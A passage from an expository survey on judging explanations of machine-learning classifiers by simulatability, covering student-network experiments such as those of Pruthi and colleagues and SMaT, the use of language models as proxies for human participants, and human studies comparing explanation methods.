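| None | 91.5 | 93.6 | 78.2 | 71.1 |
| Random | 90.6 | 94.1 | 78.2 | 75.8 |
| Trivial | 82.8 | 93.4 | 68.0 | 77.4 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 94.0 | 79.5 | 77.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 94.5 | 80.8 | 78.8 |
| Layer conductance | 92.3 | 94.1 | 81.7 | 79.5 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 96.0 | 81.1 | 78.1 |

Attention explanations raised the BERT student's accuracy from 91.5 to 93.9 per cent with 1,000 examples, while LIME made no real difference. Trivial explanations, which trained the student to attend to the opening of a review whatever it contained, reduced accuracy to 82.8 per cent.

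In the last column, random highlights raised the accuracy of the BiLSTM without attention from 71.1 to 75.8 per cent, so more than half of the 7-point gain from attention explanations could have come from adding any second task. Even the trivial explanations raised this student's accuracy by 6 points, although they did worse than no explanation in 11 of the 14 comparisons that Pruthi and colleagues report. A gain over random highlights is therefore better evidence that an explanation conveys information than a gain over no explanation.

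The teacher's accuracy of 93.5 per cent is another useful benchmark. Because there are only two labels, someone who judged the sentiment of every review correctly would match the teacher's output about 93.5 per cent of the time, even without knowing anything about the teacher. When explanations raise a student's agreement with the teacher from 91.5 to 93.9 per cent, the student may mostly have become a better judge of film reviews. At 2,000 examples, the student with attention explanations reached 95.2 per cent, which perfect judgement of sentiment could hardly achieve, so it had probably learned to reproduce some of the teacher's mistakes. Students without explanations needed more data to pass the benchmark, reaching 94.9 per cent at 8,000 examples.

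Unlike Hase and Bansal, Pruthi and colleagues did not balance their student networks' test inputs between those the teacher got right and those it got wrong. A student's overall accuracy on ordinary reviews is weak evidence of whether it can predict the teacher's errors.

### Do different students favour the same explanations?

A ranking of explanation methods from one student network would be of little use if other students produced different rankings. Pruthi and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of method pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

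Changing only one student's settings, such as its size and learning speed, hardly affected the ranking (τ = 0.95). Changing the training procedure for the same student had a larger effect, with an average τ of 0.64. Between different students, τ was 0.65 under attention regularisation and 0.47 under multitask learning. The average over all 21 pairings of student and procedure was 0.52. Without ties, this means two rankings put about three quarters of the pairs of ranked items in the same order.

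Pruthi and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate to high, but their rankings include the three controls, which mostly come near the bottom. Recalculating τ from the published ranks for the seven attribution methods alone gives an average of about 0.43. Some disagreements are large. DeepLIFT, which compares each word's effect with that of a blank reference input, ranked second only to attention when a larger BERT student learned by multitask learning. With a smaller BERT student and the same procedure, it tied for last with the trivial explanations.

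Attention explanations came first in all four rankings from BERT students. Attention regularisation trains a student to copy a pattern of attention, so explanations made from the teacher's attention might have an unfair advantage. Pruthi and colleagues reply that attention explanations also did well under multitask learning, including with the BiLSTM that has no attention mechanism. With that student, they came third at 4,000 examples and first at 8,000, for an average rank of 2.0, just behind layer conductance at 1.5.

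The results for the BiLSTM with attention support the reply even more strongly. Under attention regularisation, where the suspected advantage of attention explanations should have been greatest, layer conductance and integrated gradients both ranked above them for this student. So the training procedure can't fully explain the success of attention explanations. They may still suit students built like the teacher, because BERT students process text in the same way as the BERT teacher and may be better able to use a record of where the teacher's attention went.

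Pruthi and colleagues also compared their rankings with two common faithfulness scores. Comprehensiveness is how much the teacher's confidence drops without the highlighted words, and sufficiency is how much it drops with only those words. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The average τ between the student rankings and these scores was 0.39, but it ranged from −0.06 to 0.76 depending on the student and the score.

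LIME accounts for part of the difference. It came first on both faithfulness scores but did little to help BERT students. Pruthi and colleagues point out that LIME works from altered reviews that resemble the inputs used to compute the two scores. They also object to the scores because a review with a tenth of its words missing is unlike anything the teacher saw in training. But faithfulness and informativeness are different properties, so a low correlation between them does not show that either measure is flawed.

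### Training explanations to help a student

Pruthi and colleagues suggested using the student's accuracy as a signal for improving explanations. In *Learning to Scaffold* (2022), Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues did this with a method called Scaffold-Maximizing Training (SMaT). The name comes from education, where scaffolding means the temporary support a teacher gives a learner.

SMaT has a teacher T that never changes, an explainer with adjustable parameters φ, and a student with parameters θ. It solves two optimisation problems, one inside the other. The inner problem trains the student with the current explanations:

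θ*(φ) = the θ that minimises the average of L_sim(S_θ(x), T(x)) + β × L_expl

The first term, L_sim, is large if the student's prediction S_θ(x) differs from the teacher's output. The second, L_expl, is large if an explanation extracted from the student's own attention differs from the one that the explainer provides. It is again a Kullback-Leibler divergence, and β sets its weight. (The student's explainer has parameters of its own, which the method adjusts together with θ.)

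The outer problem adjusts the explainer according to how well the trained student does on other inputs, without explanations:

φ* = the φ that minimises the average of L_sim(S_θ*(φ)(x), T(x))

In principle, each change to the explainer requires training a new student from the beginning, which would take far too long. Fernandes and colleagues instead alternate between updating the student and updating the explainer. The student takes one training step with the current explanations. The method then calculates how a small change in φ would have altered such a step and, as a result, the student's error on the other inputs. It moves φ in the direction that reduces this error. The same student then continues from where it was, and the cycle repeats.

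The explainer combines the many attention patterns, called heads, that this type of network calculates in parallel into one set of importance scores. The film-review classifier in this experiment had 48 heads. SMaT learns only how much weight to give each head. All heads start with equal weight, and by the end many have a weight of zero.

On IMDb reviews, the median simulation accuracy of five students, in per cent, was:

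| Explanation | 500 examples | 1,000 examples | 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.0 | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| Attention, all heads equal | 83.0 | 85.7 | 90.1 |
| Attention, weighted by SMaT | 91.5 | 92.6 | 92.8 |

A student with 500 SMaT explanations did better than one with 2,000 examples and no explanations. These gains are large, but the student benefited indirectly from more data than its 500 examples, because the explainer received feedback from the teacher's outputs on further reviews. The teacher's accuracy on the student's test reviews was also 91 per cent, so a perfect judge of sentiment would have matched about 91 per cent of its outputs. Most of the improvement from 81.7 to 91.5 per cent could therefore come from learning to judge reviews correctly, rather than learning what was peculiar to the teacher.

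The gains were smaller elsewhere. In a test on photographs from 100 categories, SMaT raised accuracy from 81.2 to 83.1 per cent with 2,250 examples. With 9,000 examples, the student reached 86.0 per cent, compared with 85.9 for attention with equal weights. In a third task, the student predicted the scores that a model gave to machine translations. With 4,200 examples, the correlation between the student's scores and the teacher's rose from 0.77 to 0.86. That result depended on the function that turns the learned values into weights for the heads. With softmax, the more usual choice, the correlation was 0.74, lower than without explanations.

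### Human comparisons that did not test learning

Fernandes and colleagues also compared their explanations with human judgements. For the film classifier, they used reviews in which people had highlighted the words that justified the verdict. They measured agreement by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen highlighted word receives a higher importance score than a randomly chosen unhighlighted word. Guessing gives 0.5. SMaT's explanations scored 0.73, attention with equal weights 0.68 and integrated gradients 0.53. The best single attention head scored 0.75, but the researchers could identify it only with the help of the human highlights.

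SMaT's advantage was less clear on the translation task. For words in the original sentence, SMaT scored 0.66, while a simple method that measures how sensitive the output is to each word scored 0.67. For words in the translation, SMaT scored 0.60 and the simple method scored 0.59.

For the photographs, three volunteers ranked four explanations of each image by how close they were to the way the volunteers would explain a similar decision. The explanations were unlabelled and in random order. SMaT came first by a wide margin, followed by attention with equal weights. The researchers knew the volunteers, who were graduates or graduate students, but the random order and missing labels should have limited any bias.

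All of these comparisons measured how closely the explanations resembled human ones. None tested whether people could study the explanations and then predict the teacher's outputs on new inputs, as the student networks had to. An explanation of the classifier that follows scores could get a high AUC for highlighting "poorly acted" and still teach a reader the wrong rule.

Fernandes and colleagues conclude that helping a student network is a good proxy for producing humanlike explanations. Their results give this some support for film reviews and photographs, but don't directly support the claim that the same explanations would help a human student. They also advise caution about judging explanations by simulatability alone.

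### Surrogates that see the explanations at test time

Researchers still use student networks in place of people, but not always under Pruthi and colleagues' rules. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) trained what they call an agent model as "a surrogate for human understanding". Sun's doctoral thesis, submitted in July 2026, reprints the experiment.

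The experiment compared highlights on single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. The explained models were BERT and BART, both pretrained language models. The tasks were to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another and to check a claim against evidence. One agent received each text with the important parts in angle brackets and ranked by importance, while a second agent received the plain text. The gain from the explanations was the difference between the two agents' F1 scores, which here measure how well an agent reproduces each of the explained model's labels.

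This design differs from Pruthi and colleagues' in two ways. The agent always had the same architecture as the model it had to predict, whereas Pruthi and colleagues included students with a different architecture so that their results would not depend on a match with the teacher. The agent also received explanations at test time, so its score reflects how useful an explanation is for the case at hand but gives little evidence of what the agent could do without them.

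Every type of highlight produced a gain, from 0.6 to 8.3 points, and pairs of phrases usually produced the largest. But the order could change with how the agent received the highlights. When the researchers took the highlights for the sentence pairs from BERT's attention weights and marked them with angle brackets, pairs of phrases gave a gain of 2.0 points and pairs of words gave 0.6. When they appended the same highlights to the end of the text, pairs of words gave the larger gain, 3.1 points compared with 2.4.

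Sun and colleagues acknowledge that written explanations can leak the answer at test time, but they argue that highlights add no information because every word is already in the input. The choice of which words to highlight can still carry information, as it does in the code that highlights the first or second word of a review. The researchers included random highlights in their other tests but not in this one. Without that control, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the reasons for an output and how much from other effects of marking the text.

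The paper recommends follow-up studies with people but argues that they are not necessary at this stage, partly because automated simulatability "correlates strongly with human studies". It cites Pruthi and colleagues for this correlation, but their trial with crowdworkers found no statistically significant differences between explanations, so it cannot establish it. The thesis repeats the claim unchanged.

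## What a network's learning can show about a person's

Researchers who train student networks usually hope to learn whether an explanation would help people. Getting from a network's accuracy to that conclusion takes an argument with four steps:

1. The network predicted better with the explanation than without it.
2. So the explanation carries information that the network can use.
3. What the network can use, a person can use.
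4. So the explanation is informative to people.

Researchers can measure step 1 directly. Step 2 follows if they rule out other causes of the gain. For example, random highlights raised the accuracy of one of Pruthi and colleagues' student models by nearly 5 points. Step 2 is then a claim about usable information, with networks as the class of predictors.

Step 3 is the doubtful one, and no experiment on networks alone can support it. Even if it is true, step 4 doesn't quite follow. Someone who can already judge a review from its wording can easily understand a highlight on "poorly acted" but may learn nothing from it.

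Step 3 can also mean different things:

- Sufficiency: if an explanation helps the network, it will help people.
- Screening: if an explanation does not help the network, it will not help people.
- Rank order: an explanation that helps the network more will help people more.

A researcher who wants to skip the human study needs sufficiency. Screening is enough to discard weak candidates before a human study, and rank order is enough to choose the better of two methods.

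### Sufficiency

The best argument for sufficiency is that people start with much more than a student network does. They know the language and what film reviews are for, and they can be told that the highlighted words mattered. If a network without these advantages can learn something from highlights that carries over to new reviews, a person should be able to as well.

An explanation can help a student network learn without being useful to a person. For example, a student network of the same design as the teacher could copy a complete list of the teacher's weights, but a person could do nothing with that list. To rule this out, Pruthi and colleagues require explanations to be readable and include students whose design differs from the teacher's.

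Requiring explanations to be readable excludes the weights, but this requirement relies on a judgement about people that did not come from testing networks. The number of weights also matters, not just their format. Pruthi and colleagues note that weights are a reasonable explanation of a simple model, such as a linear model with a few parameters. A person can read five weights but not a hundred million, and only tests with people could show where between the two an explanation stops being useful. Using students of a different design from the teacher prevents them from copying its weights, but a program with those weights could still run the teacher to label any number of new reviews, then train a student of any design on them.

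Learning from even a readable explanation may require far more examples than a person will ever see. Pruthi and colleagues trained some student models on 8,000 reviews, while each participant in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) saw 15 training examples. Suppose every review contains a score and the word "film", and a poor attribution method highlights the score in 12 per cent of reviews and "film" in 10 per cent. The expected difference over 15 reviews is less than one highlight, which nobody could notice, but over 8,000 reviews the method would highlight the score about 960 times and "film" about 800 times, and a network could learn from that difference.

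Training the student on 15 examples would make the comparison look fairer, but most networks would learn very little from so few, with or without explanations. Pruthi and colleagues never used fewer than 250. Even with the same number of examples, the comparison would be uneven, because a person brings knowledge to the task that the network may have to learn from the examples.

### Screening

Screening can be true even if sufficiency is false. Student networks can go through thousands of explanations without getting tired or bored. If a network learns nothing from an explanation despite those advantages, a person with 15 examples and half an hour will probably learn little from it. Chen, Johnson and colleagues use networks to pick promising explanations for human studies rather than to replace the studies.

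A short hint can be a counterexample to this argument. Suppose each review in the training set comes with the sentence "The classifier goes by the stars". Anyone familiar with film reviews will take this to mean ratings, look for "4/10" in the next review, and predict the output correctly. A student network that starts with no knowledge of English cannot use the sentence to tell positive outputs from negative ones, because the same sentence comes with every review. The explanation gain is therefore zero, and screening would reject what may be the most useful explanation.

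Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) give a similar example in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. A summary of a model's accuracy that is the same for every case contains no information about the case at hand. It can still help people if they learn from it that the model is unreliable and fall back on what they know. Guo and colleagues also describe the opposite situation, in which an agent has no idea how inputs and predictions relate to the truth. This agent cannot judge an explanation, and can benefit only if the explanation contains direct information about the answer.

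A pretrained language model has probably learned what stars mean in a film review, so it might pass the hint test. But the result depends on whether the model has learned the same things the intended readers know. A hint that compares the classifier to a character in an obscure novel might help the model and baffle nearly every reader.

When screening with a network wrongly rules out an explanation, the error is also hard to discover, because the explanation is not then tested in a human study. If an explanation wrongly passes the screening, the human study that follows will probably show that it doesn't help.

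### Rank order

The claim that networks and people would rank explanations in the same order seems the most modest of the three. A network that learns far more than people do might still show which of two explanations is better, just as a thermometer that reads ten degrees too high can still show which of two rooms is warmer. This would work if the same property made explanations useful to both networks and people. Highlighting the words that the classifier actually relies on could be one such property.

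The weights and the hint are counterexamples here too, because the weights would rank first for a network and last for people, and the hint could rank last for a network and first for people. A researcher can exclude such extreme cases by comparing only explanations of one kind, as Pruthi and colleagues did with highlights.

The number of examples may also matter. Gradient norm, one of the seven methods, scores each word by how sensitive the output is to small changes in it. When a BERT student was trained on 4,000 reviews with multitask learning, gradient norm raised its accuracy by 0.7 points and LIME raised it by 0.4. With 8,000 reviews, gradient norm lowered accuracy by 0.7 points and LIME raised it by 0.1. Differences this small may be due to chance, but they give no reason to expect that a ranking at 8,000 examples would hold at 15.

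Different student networks give only moderately similar results, which is another reason for caution. When two networks rank a pair of explanations differently, at most one ranking can match people's. A ranking is more believable when the difference is large and appears in every student network. Chen, Johnson and colleagues likewise advise researchers to rely on statistically significant differences between networks, because smaller ones may not carry over to people.

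### What an explanation is worth for a decision

Guo and colleagues ask how much an explanation improves decisions, and they separate three quantities that a single accuracy figure can conflate. In their framework, someone sees signals, which may include the input, the model's output and an explanation. That person then chooses an action a without knowing the true state s, and receives a score u(a, s). In a simulation test, the state is the classifier's output, the action is a prediction of that output, and the score is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it isn't.

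The benchmark is an ideal agent that knows exactly how likely each state is, given any combination of signals, and always chooses the best action. Its expected score with signals V is

R_V = average over signals v of max_a E[u(a, s) | v]

R_∅ is the ideal agent's score without any signals, when it has to choose the same action every time. Writing X for the input and H for the decisions people make without the explanation, the three quantities are:

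- Theoretic value, R_X − R_∅, is the most that any agent could gain from using the information in the input.
- Human-complementary value, R_X − R_H, is the part of that gain which people's decisions do not already capture. R_H is the score that the ideal agent could reach if it saw only those decisions.
- Behavioural value is people's average score with the explanation minus their average score without it, preferably from a randomised experiment.

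The theoretic value is calculated without the explanation, so it is the same for every explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal agent that already has the input and the model's output. The explanation is computed from those two things, so it can't contain any information about the state that they lack. Explanations can help only agents who fall short of the ideal, such as people who overlook a score in a long review. The theoretic value is therefore an upper limit for the task.

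Guo and colleagues compare explanations by dividing the ceiling into two parts. For an explanation Z, R_Z − R_∅ is what an ideal agent could gain from the explanation alone, and R_X − R_Z is what the agent would still have to get from the input.

The proof assumes an agent that already knows how the signals relate to the state. In a simulation test, that means knowing how the classifier responds to reviews, which is what a student has to find out. Highlights on the scores can therefore teach something about the classifier even to a perfect reasoner that has seen only a few examples.

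Suppose the film classifier labels half of 1,000 reviews negative. Without any signals, the ideal agent is right 50 per cent of the time. With the full review it is always right, so the theoretic value is 50 percentage points. If people go by the wording, which disagrees with the score in 100 reviews, evenly split between positive and negative, they match the classifier on 90 per cent of reviews. This leaves a human-complementary value of 10 points. If highlights on the scores then raise people's accuracy to 93 per cent, the behavioural value is 3 points out of a possible 10.

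If a trained network receives explanations at test time, its accuracy on new cases is a conservative estimate of what the ideal agent could do with the same signals. A network that sees only the explanation therefore gives a lower bound on R_Z. This bound belongs to the theoretic side of the framework, which concerns what someone could do with the explanation rather than what people will do.

The explanation gain of Pruthi and colleagues looks more like behavioural value, because it compares learners with and without explanations. The learners are networks, which no longer have the explanations when they make their predictions. The gain is the behavioural value for those networks under that procedure, so treating it as the value for people means accepting step 3.

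Neither kind of network can estimate the human-complementary value, which requires a record of what people decide without explanations. Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that this omission can matter a great deal. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They did badly on their own, and their unaided decisions captured at most about a fifth of the theoretic value. Highlights raised their accuracy by 10 points, but random highlights raised it by 7. In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. Their own decisions already contained nearly all the information they could have got from the explanations, which changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. A network that had not yet learned what a positive review looks like might have gained from the same explanations.

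Guo and colleagues suggest testing a few people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what those people miss. This takes much less work than a full comparison of explanation methods, and a researcher who uses student networks could do it too.

Even their own demonstrations did not always include people. In a medical example, a rule-based program that read radiology reports supplied the "human" decisions. In another, the language model Qwen3-14B took the place of human auditors. Its task was to detect whether a language model had been trained on toxic comments, using descriptions of patterns in that model's internal activity. The ideal agent gained almost nothing from more than three patterns, but Qwen3-14B kept improving up to five, and its accuracy was then 4 points higher than with none. This gain is a behavioural value for Qwen3-14B, and human auditors might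 have gained more or less.

### Does predicting a model amount to understanding it?

Suppose that reviewers who give low scores also tend to write short paragraphs. A learner notices the pattern, predicts "negative" whenever the paragraphs are short, and matches the film classifier on nearly every test review. The learner scores very well on simulation accuracy but does not know that the classifier follows scores and cannot say why short paragraphs should matter.

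The philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim held in 1948 that an adequate explanation of an event could have been used to predict it. The converse, that whatever predicts an event also explains it, is harder to defend, because a falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it. The short paragraphs likewise predict without explaining. Alison Hills argued in 2016 that understanding why something is so takes several abilities, including following an explanation, putting it into one's own words, and drawing the right conclusions about similar cases. A simulation test measures only the last of these, and the learner who counts paragraphs lacks the others.

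On the other side, one can argue that the test was too easy. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward ties explanation to questions about what would have happened if things had been different. If the researcher changes "4/10" to "9/10" and leaves the paragraphs alone, the learner will predict the wrong output. A learner who got every such change right would have a strong claim to understand the classifier, even without being able to state the rule. Failing to state the right reason is also weaker evidence that someone doesn't understand than it seems, because people often misreport the reasons for their decisions. This may apply to the participants in Baer and colleagues' study who predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern.

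The second view seems the better guide for designing tests, since editing inputs is far easier than settling what understanding is. But on that view, prediction is good evidence of understanding only if the test inputs separate the features the real rule uses from those that merely correlate with them. Ordinary test reviews don't do this, because their wording, scores and paragraph lengths usually vary together.

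Networks' mistakes may also differ from people's. GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of 30 of these scenarios by altering a few words. In one, cutting off a local elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, with negative numbers meaning immoral. The rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small model released in 2024, hardly changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. The model also still rated closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour as immoral when the neighbour was replaced with a mosquito.

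Newer models may handle these sentences well, but the problem for testing is more general. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, discuss what other researchers have named "potemkin understanding". For example, a model might define metaphor correctly but fail to recognise metaphors that would be easy for anyone who could define the term. Exams work for people because someone who passes one part can usually do the rest. The same score from a network supports a weaker conclusion until someone has tested the rest.

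### Showing that a proxy is interchangeable with people

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways to justify using language models as proxies for human participants in behavioural experiments. One is to show that the proxy behaves enough like people to be interchangeable with them, and the other is to correct the proxy's results statistically with data from people.

Researchers usually try to show that a proxy is interchangeable with people by comparing the two in some experiments and, if the results are similar, using the proxy alone in others. Hullman and colleagues give two conditions that would make this valid, based on an econometric analysis by Ludwig and colleagues. First, the proxy's training data must not include the test material, because otherwise its performance on that material would overstate its performance on anything new. Second, replacing people with the proxy must not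 change the averages from which researchers calculate an effect. In practice, this means the proxy's errors must not vary with whatever the researchers are studying.

For explanations, the second condition allows the proxy to be better than people at predicting the classifier, as long as its advantage is the same with and without explanations. If it overestimates human accuracy by 5 points in both cases, the errors cancel and the estimated gain from explanations is correct. If it overestimates by 8 points with explanations and 2 points without, the estimated gain is 6 points too high, and an explanation that does nothing for people would appear to help them considerably.

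High accuracy does not prevent this. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation in which a model's labels were 90 per cent accurate, but an estimate based on them was biased by roughly 30 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time. They also point out that a researcher who could be sure the second condition held would no longer need the simulation.

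Cui, Li and Zhou compared language models with people across 156 experiments in psychology and management. The models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81 per cent of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant in people.

A proxy with both of these rates would be a very poor test of explanations. If 20 out of 100 explanation methods help people, the proxy would show a benefit for about 16 of those 20 and for about 66 of the 80 that don't help. Only 16 of the 82 apparent successes would be real, or about one in five, which is no better than choosing methods at random. This is a worst case, because the two rates are maximums that may come from different models, and some effects that were not significant in people may still exist.

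More recent results support limited uses. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) used ratings of political headlines, made with or without an AI's assessment of their credibility. Language models reproduced the presence and direction of effects, but not necessarily their size or how they differed between groups. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that simulated participants reproduced the direction of human responses in three foreign-policy experiments, and they recommend such simulations for identifying treatments worth testing on people. This use is closer to screening and rank order than to sufficiency.

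All of these models were meant to answer as people would. A student network trained on a classifier's outputs has never learned to imitate people, so there is even less reason to treat it as interchangeable with them.

### Correcting a proxy with a small human sample

Statistical correction does not require the proxy to resemble people on average. The researcher tests a small number of people, obtains the proxy's predictions for the same cases, and measures how far off they are. The proxy then makes predictions for a much larger number of cases without people. One such method, called prediction-powered inference, estimates an average human result as

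estimate = people's average − λ × (proxy's average on the same cases − proxy's average on the other cases)

λ sets how much the proxy influences the estimate. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human data. Suppose people correctly predict the classifier's output on 70 per cent of 100 reviews, and a proxy does so on 85 per cent of them. On 10,000 other reviews of the same kind, the proxy scores 88 per cent. The 100 reviews were apparently a little harder than usual, so with λ = 1 the estimate of human accuracy rises to 70 − (85 − 88), or 73 per cent. The 15-point gap between the proxy and people does not bias the estimate, because the formula uses only the difference between the proxy's two averages.

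What matters is whether the proxy finds the same cases difficult as people do. If ρ is the correlation between human and proxy results on the same cases, n the number of cases with human data and N the number without, the largest possible reduction in the estimate's variance is

ρ² / (1 + n/N)

With a correlation of 0.5 and a very large N, the variance falls by a quarter, so 75 human results give as precise an estimate as 100 did before. With a correlation of 0.1, it falls by 1 per cent. A network that predicts almost every output correctly might be of little use here, because its successes and failures would hardly help predict which reviews people get wrong.

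In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found that a proxy can reproduce an average effect and still fail this test. They studied "digital twins", which are language models prompted with detailed information about particular people, in 12 behavioural experiments. In one, on how the framing of a choice affects decisions, the standardised effect was 0.76 for people and 0.94 for their twins. But within each version of the experiment, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was only 0.003, so the twins could not reduce the amount of human data needed. The highest correlation in any experiment was 0.26, which could reduce the variance by at most 6.7 per cent, and in that experiment the twins' average effect was in the wrong direction.

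The twins would have needed a correlation of about 0.32 to make up for a missing tenth of the human participants, and they did not reach it in any of the 12 experiments. Wang and colleagues then tried newer models, including GPT-5.4, on political questions to which a person's party was directly relevant. The best reduction in variance was 6.9 per cent.

Hullman and colleagues report slightly larger gains elsewhere. In a study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was equivalent to adding at most 1,275 human decisions, and two large surveys showed improvements of up to 14 per cent. They ask whether researchers with enough human data to estimate the correction reliably might be just as happy with the human data alone. In Hase and Bansal's study of explanations, a 13 per cent improvement would have been equivalent to adding about four undergraduates.

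## Experiments that compare networks with people

Few studies have tested the same explanations on both networks and people. In some of these studies, the people took a different test from the networks, which makes it hard to interpret a match or mismatch between their results.

### Highlights that helped student networks

Pruthi and colleagues added a small human trial to their experiments on student networks. Thirty crowdworkers, divided into three groups, each saw 60 film reviews and tried to learn how the BERT classifier judged them. Forty of the reviews had highlights, which came from LIME for one group, from the classifier's attention for another, and were chosen at random for the control group. The workers had to predict the classifier's output on the other 20, which had no highlights.

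Attention explanations helped BERT students the most, while LIME helped them little. Crowdworkers scored 69 per cent with attention, 68 per cent with LIME and 75 per cent with random highlights.

None of these differences was statistically significant. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the type of highlight had no effect, was 0.14 for random highlights compared with attention and 0.35 for random highlights compared with LIME. If the researchers used an ordinary t-test on groups of ten, these values imply margins of error of about 8 and 15 percentage points. Attention explanations raised the accuracy of BERT students by no more than 2.6 points. The trial could easily have missed a benefit of that size in people, or a moderate harm.

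The crowdworkers' test was also harder than the networks'. Pruthi and colleagues, like Hase and Bansal, chose the reviews so that the classifier was wrong about half of them. A worker who judged every review correctly would therefore have scored only 50 per cent. The workers scored well above that, so they had either picked up something about the classifier's mistakes or misjudged some of the same reviews. No group worked without highlights, so it is impossible to tell how much any of the highlights contributed.

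The student networks predicted outputs on ordinary reviews, and a gain on that test does not correspond to a fixed gain on the crowdworkers' test. Suppose explanations raise a student's accuracy on ordinary reviews by 1 point. If the whole gain comes from the 6.5 per cent of reviews that the classifier gets wrong, accuracy on those reviews must have risen by about 15 points, and the student would gain nearly 8 points on the crowdworkers' test. If the gain comes entirely from reviews that the classifier gets right, the student would gain only about half a point on the crowdworkers' test. Testing the students on the crowdworkers' reviews would have removed this uncertainty.

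Chen, Johnson and colleagues later cited the trial as showing a "significant difference" between the human and network results, and Sun and colleagues cited it as showing a strong correlation. The trial is too small to support either claim. It gives no evidence that networks and people rank explanations in the same order, and only very weak evidence that they don't.

### Editing reviews to change the output

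Pruthi and colleagues suspected that people learn little about a model from a few fixed examples and would learn more by trying out their own inputs. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) let participants do this with two models that sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake, a task on which people are only about 60 per cent accurate. A linear model, which adds up a weight for each word, was right 88 per cent of the time, and a BERT model was right 90 per cent of the time. The researchers chose the task partly because participants would have few ideas of their own about what makes a review fake.

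Each participant spent 90 minutes on 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. They first guessed the model's output, then had three minutes to edit the review to make the model less confident. The screen showed the new output and confidence as they worked. They could shorten "My husband and I" to "We", for instance, but not change what the guest had thought of the hotel. Explanations appeared only with the training reviews. A test review followed every two training reviews, because Hase and Bansal's participants had complained that they had forgotten what they learned by the time they were tested.

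No explanation clearly helped people predict the outputs of either model. For the linear model, participants who had seen its word weights predicted 54.5 per cent of outputs correctly, compared with 53.1 per cent for those who had not.

Participants' edits changed the linear model's output on 36.7 per cent of reviews while its weights were on the screen, compared with 8.2 per cent for participants without explanations. In the test, when nobody had explanations, the two groups changed the output on 16.0 and 15.0 per cent of reviews. A smaller benefit may have lasted, since participants who had seen the weights lowered the model's confidence by 8.9 points on average in the test and the others by 5.9. Studies with the same explanations and the same kind of participant can therefore reach very different results depending on whether the explanations stay on the screen during the test.

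For the BERT model, neither LIME nor integrated gradients improved people's edits, although integrated gradients had helped several of Pruthi and colleagues' student networks. Those networks learned from film reviews, so the contrast is only a hint that what helps networks may not help people.

People did benefit from explanations produced by a student model. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT and showed participants how it weighted the words in each review, along with the words that had the largest weights overall. These participants lowered BERT's confidence significantly more than participants without explanations. Arora and colleagues used the student model to produce explanations, whereas Pruthi and colleagues used student models to test them. A person can read what a linear model has learned because it is stored as one number per word. The result therefore provides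 little evidence about explanations that improve a student network whose knowledge nobody can read.

Arora and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no automated measure of explanation quality that had been shown to correlate with a human one.

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, tested whether people could answer questions using rationales written by a large language model. Writing rationales can greatly improve a model's own answers, but the rationales often gave people little help. The model's performance on the task and the similarity of its rationales to human-written ones were both poor predictors of how useful the rationales were to people. A better predictor was whether a rationale helped readers answer similar questions they had not yet seen. This gives some support to tests on new inputs, such as the student-teacher test, but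 it does not show that a network would benefit from the same rationales as a person.

### Agents trained on what participants see

The most direct comparison comes from Chen, Johnson and colleagues, who designed their networks to go through the same study as the human participants. They call the method SimEvals, short for simulated evaluations, and call each network an agent. It has three steps:

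1. The researchers assemble a set of cases. Each contains the information that a participant would see, including any explanation, and the correct answer to the question the participant would have to answer.
2. They train a separate agent for each type of explanation, and another for the condition without explanations.
3. They measure each agent's accuracy on new cases, which also come with explanations.

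Researchers can ask any question that an explanation might help someone answer, not only what the model will output, as long as they know the answer themselves. Chen and colleagues used three questions.

The first task was counterfactual reasoning. Participants saw the height, length and price of a piece of furniture and had to say whether the price would go up if the piece were longer. Every piece had its own pricing model, so participants couldn't learn a general rule about length and price, only how to use the importance scores that most of them saw next to the measurements.

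People can come close to answering this question from LIME's scores. LIME approximates the model with a straight line for furniture similar to the piece in question, so a positive score for length normally means that the price rises with length. SHAP, another attribution method, divides a model's output among the features. A positive SHAP score means that the current length contributes to a high price, but a longer piece could still be cheaper. The third type of score came from a generalised additive model (GAM), a simple model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature. In the GAM condition, the prices also came from the GAM, so that group differed from the others in its prices as well as its explanations.

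In the data-bug task, participants had to decide whether a model that predicts incomes had learned from faulty data. In the faulty data, the researchers had replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age. Participants saw plots of the importance scores for 1,000 people, and the agents received the underlying numbers.

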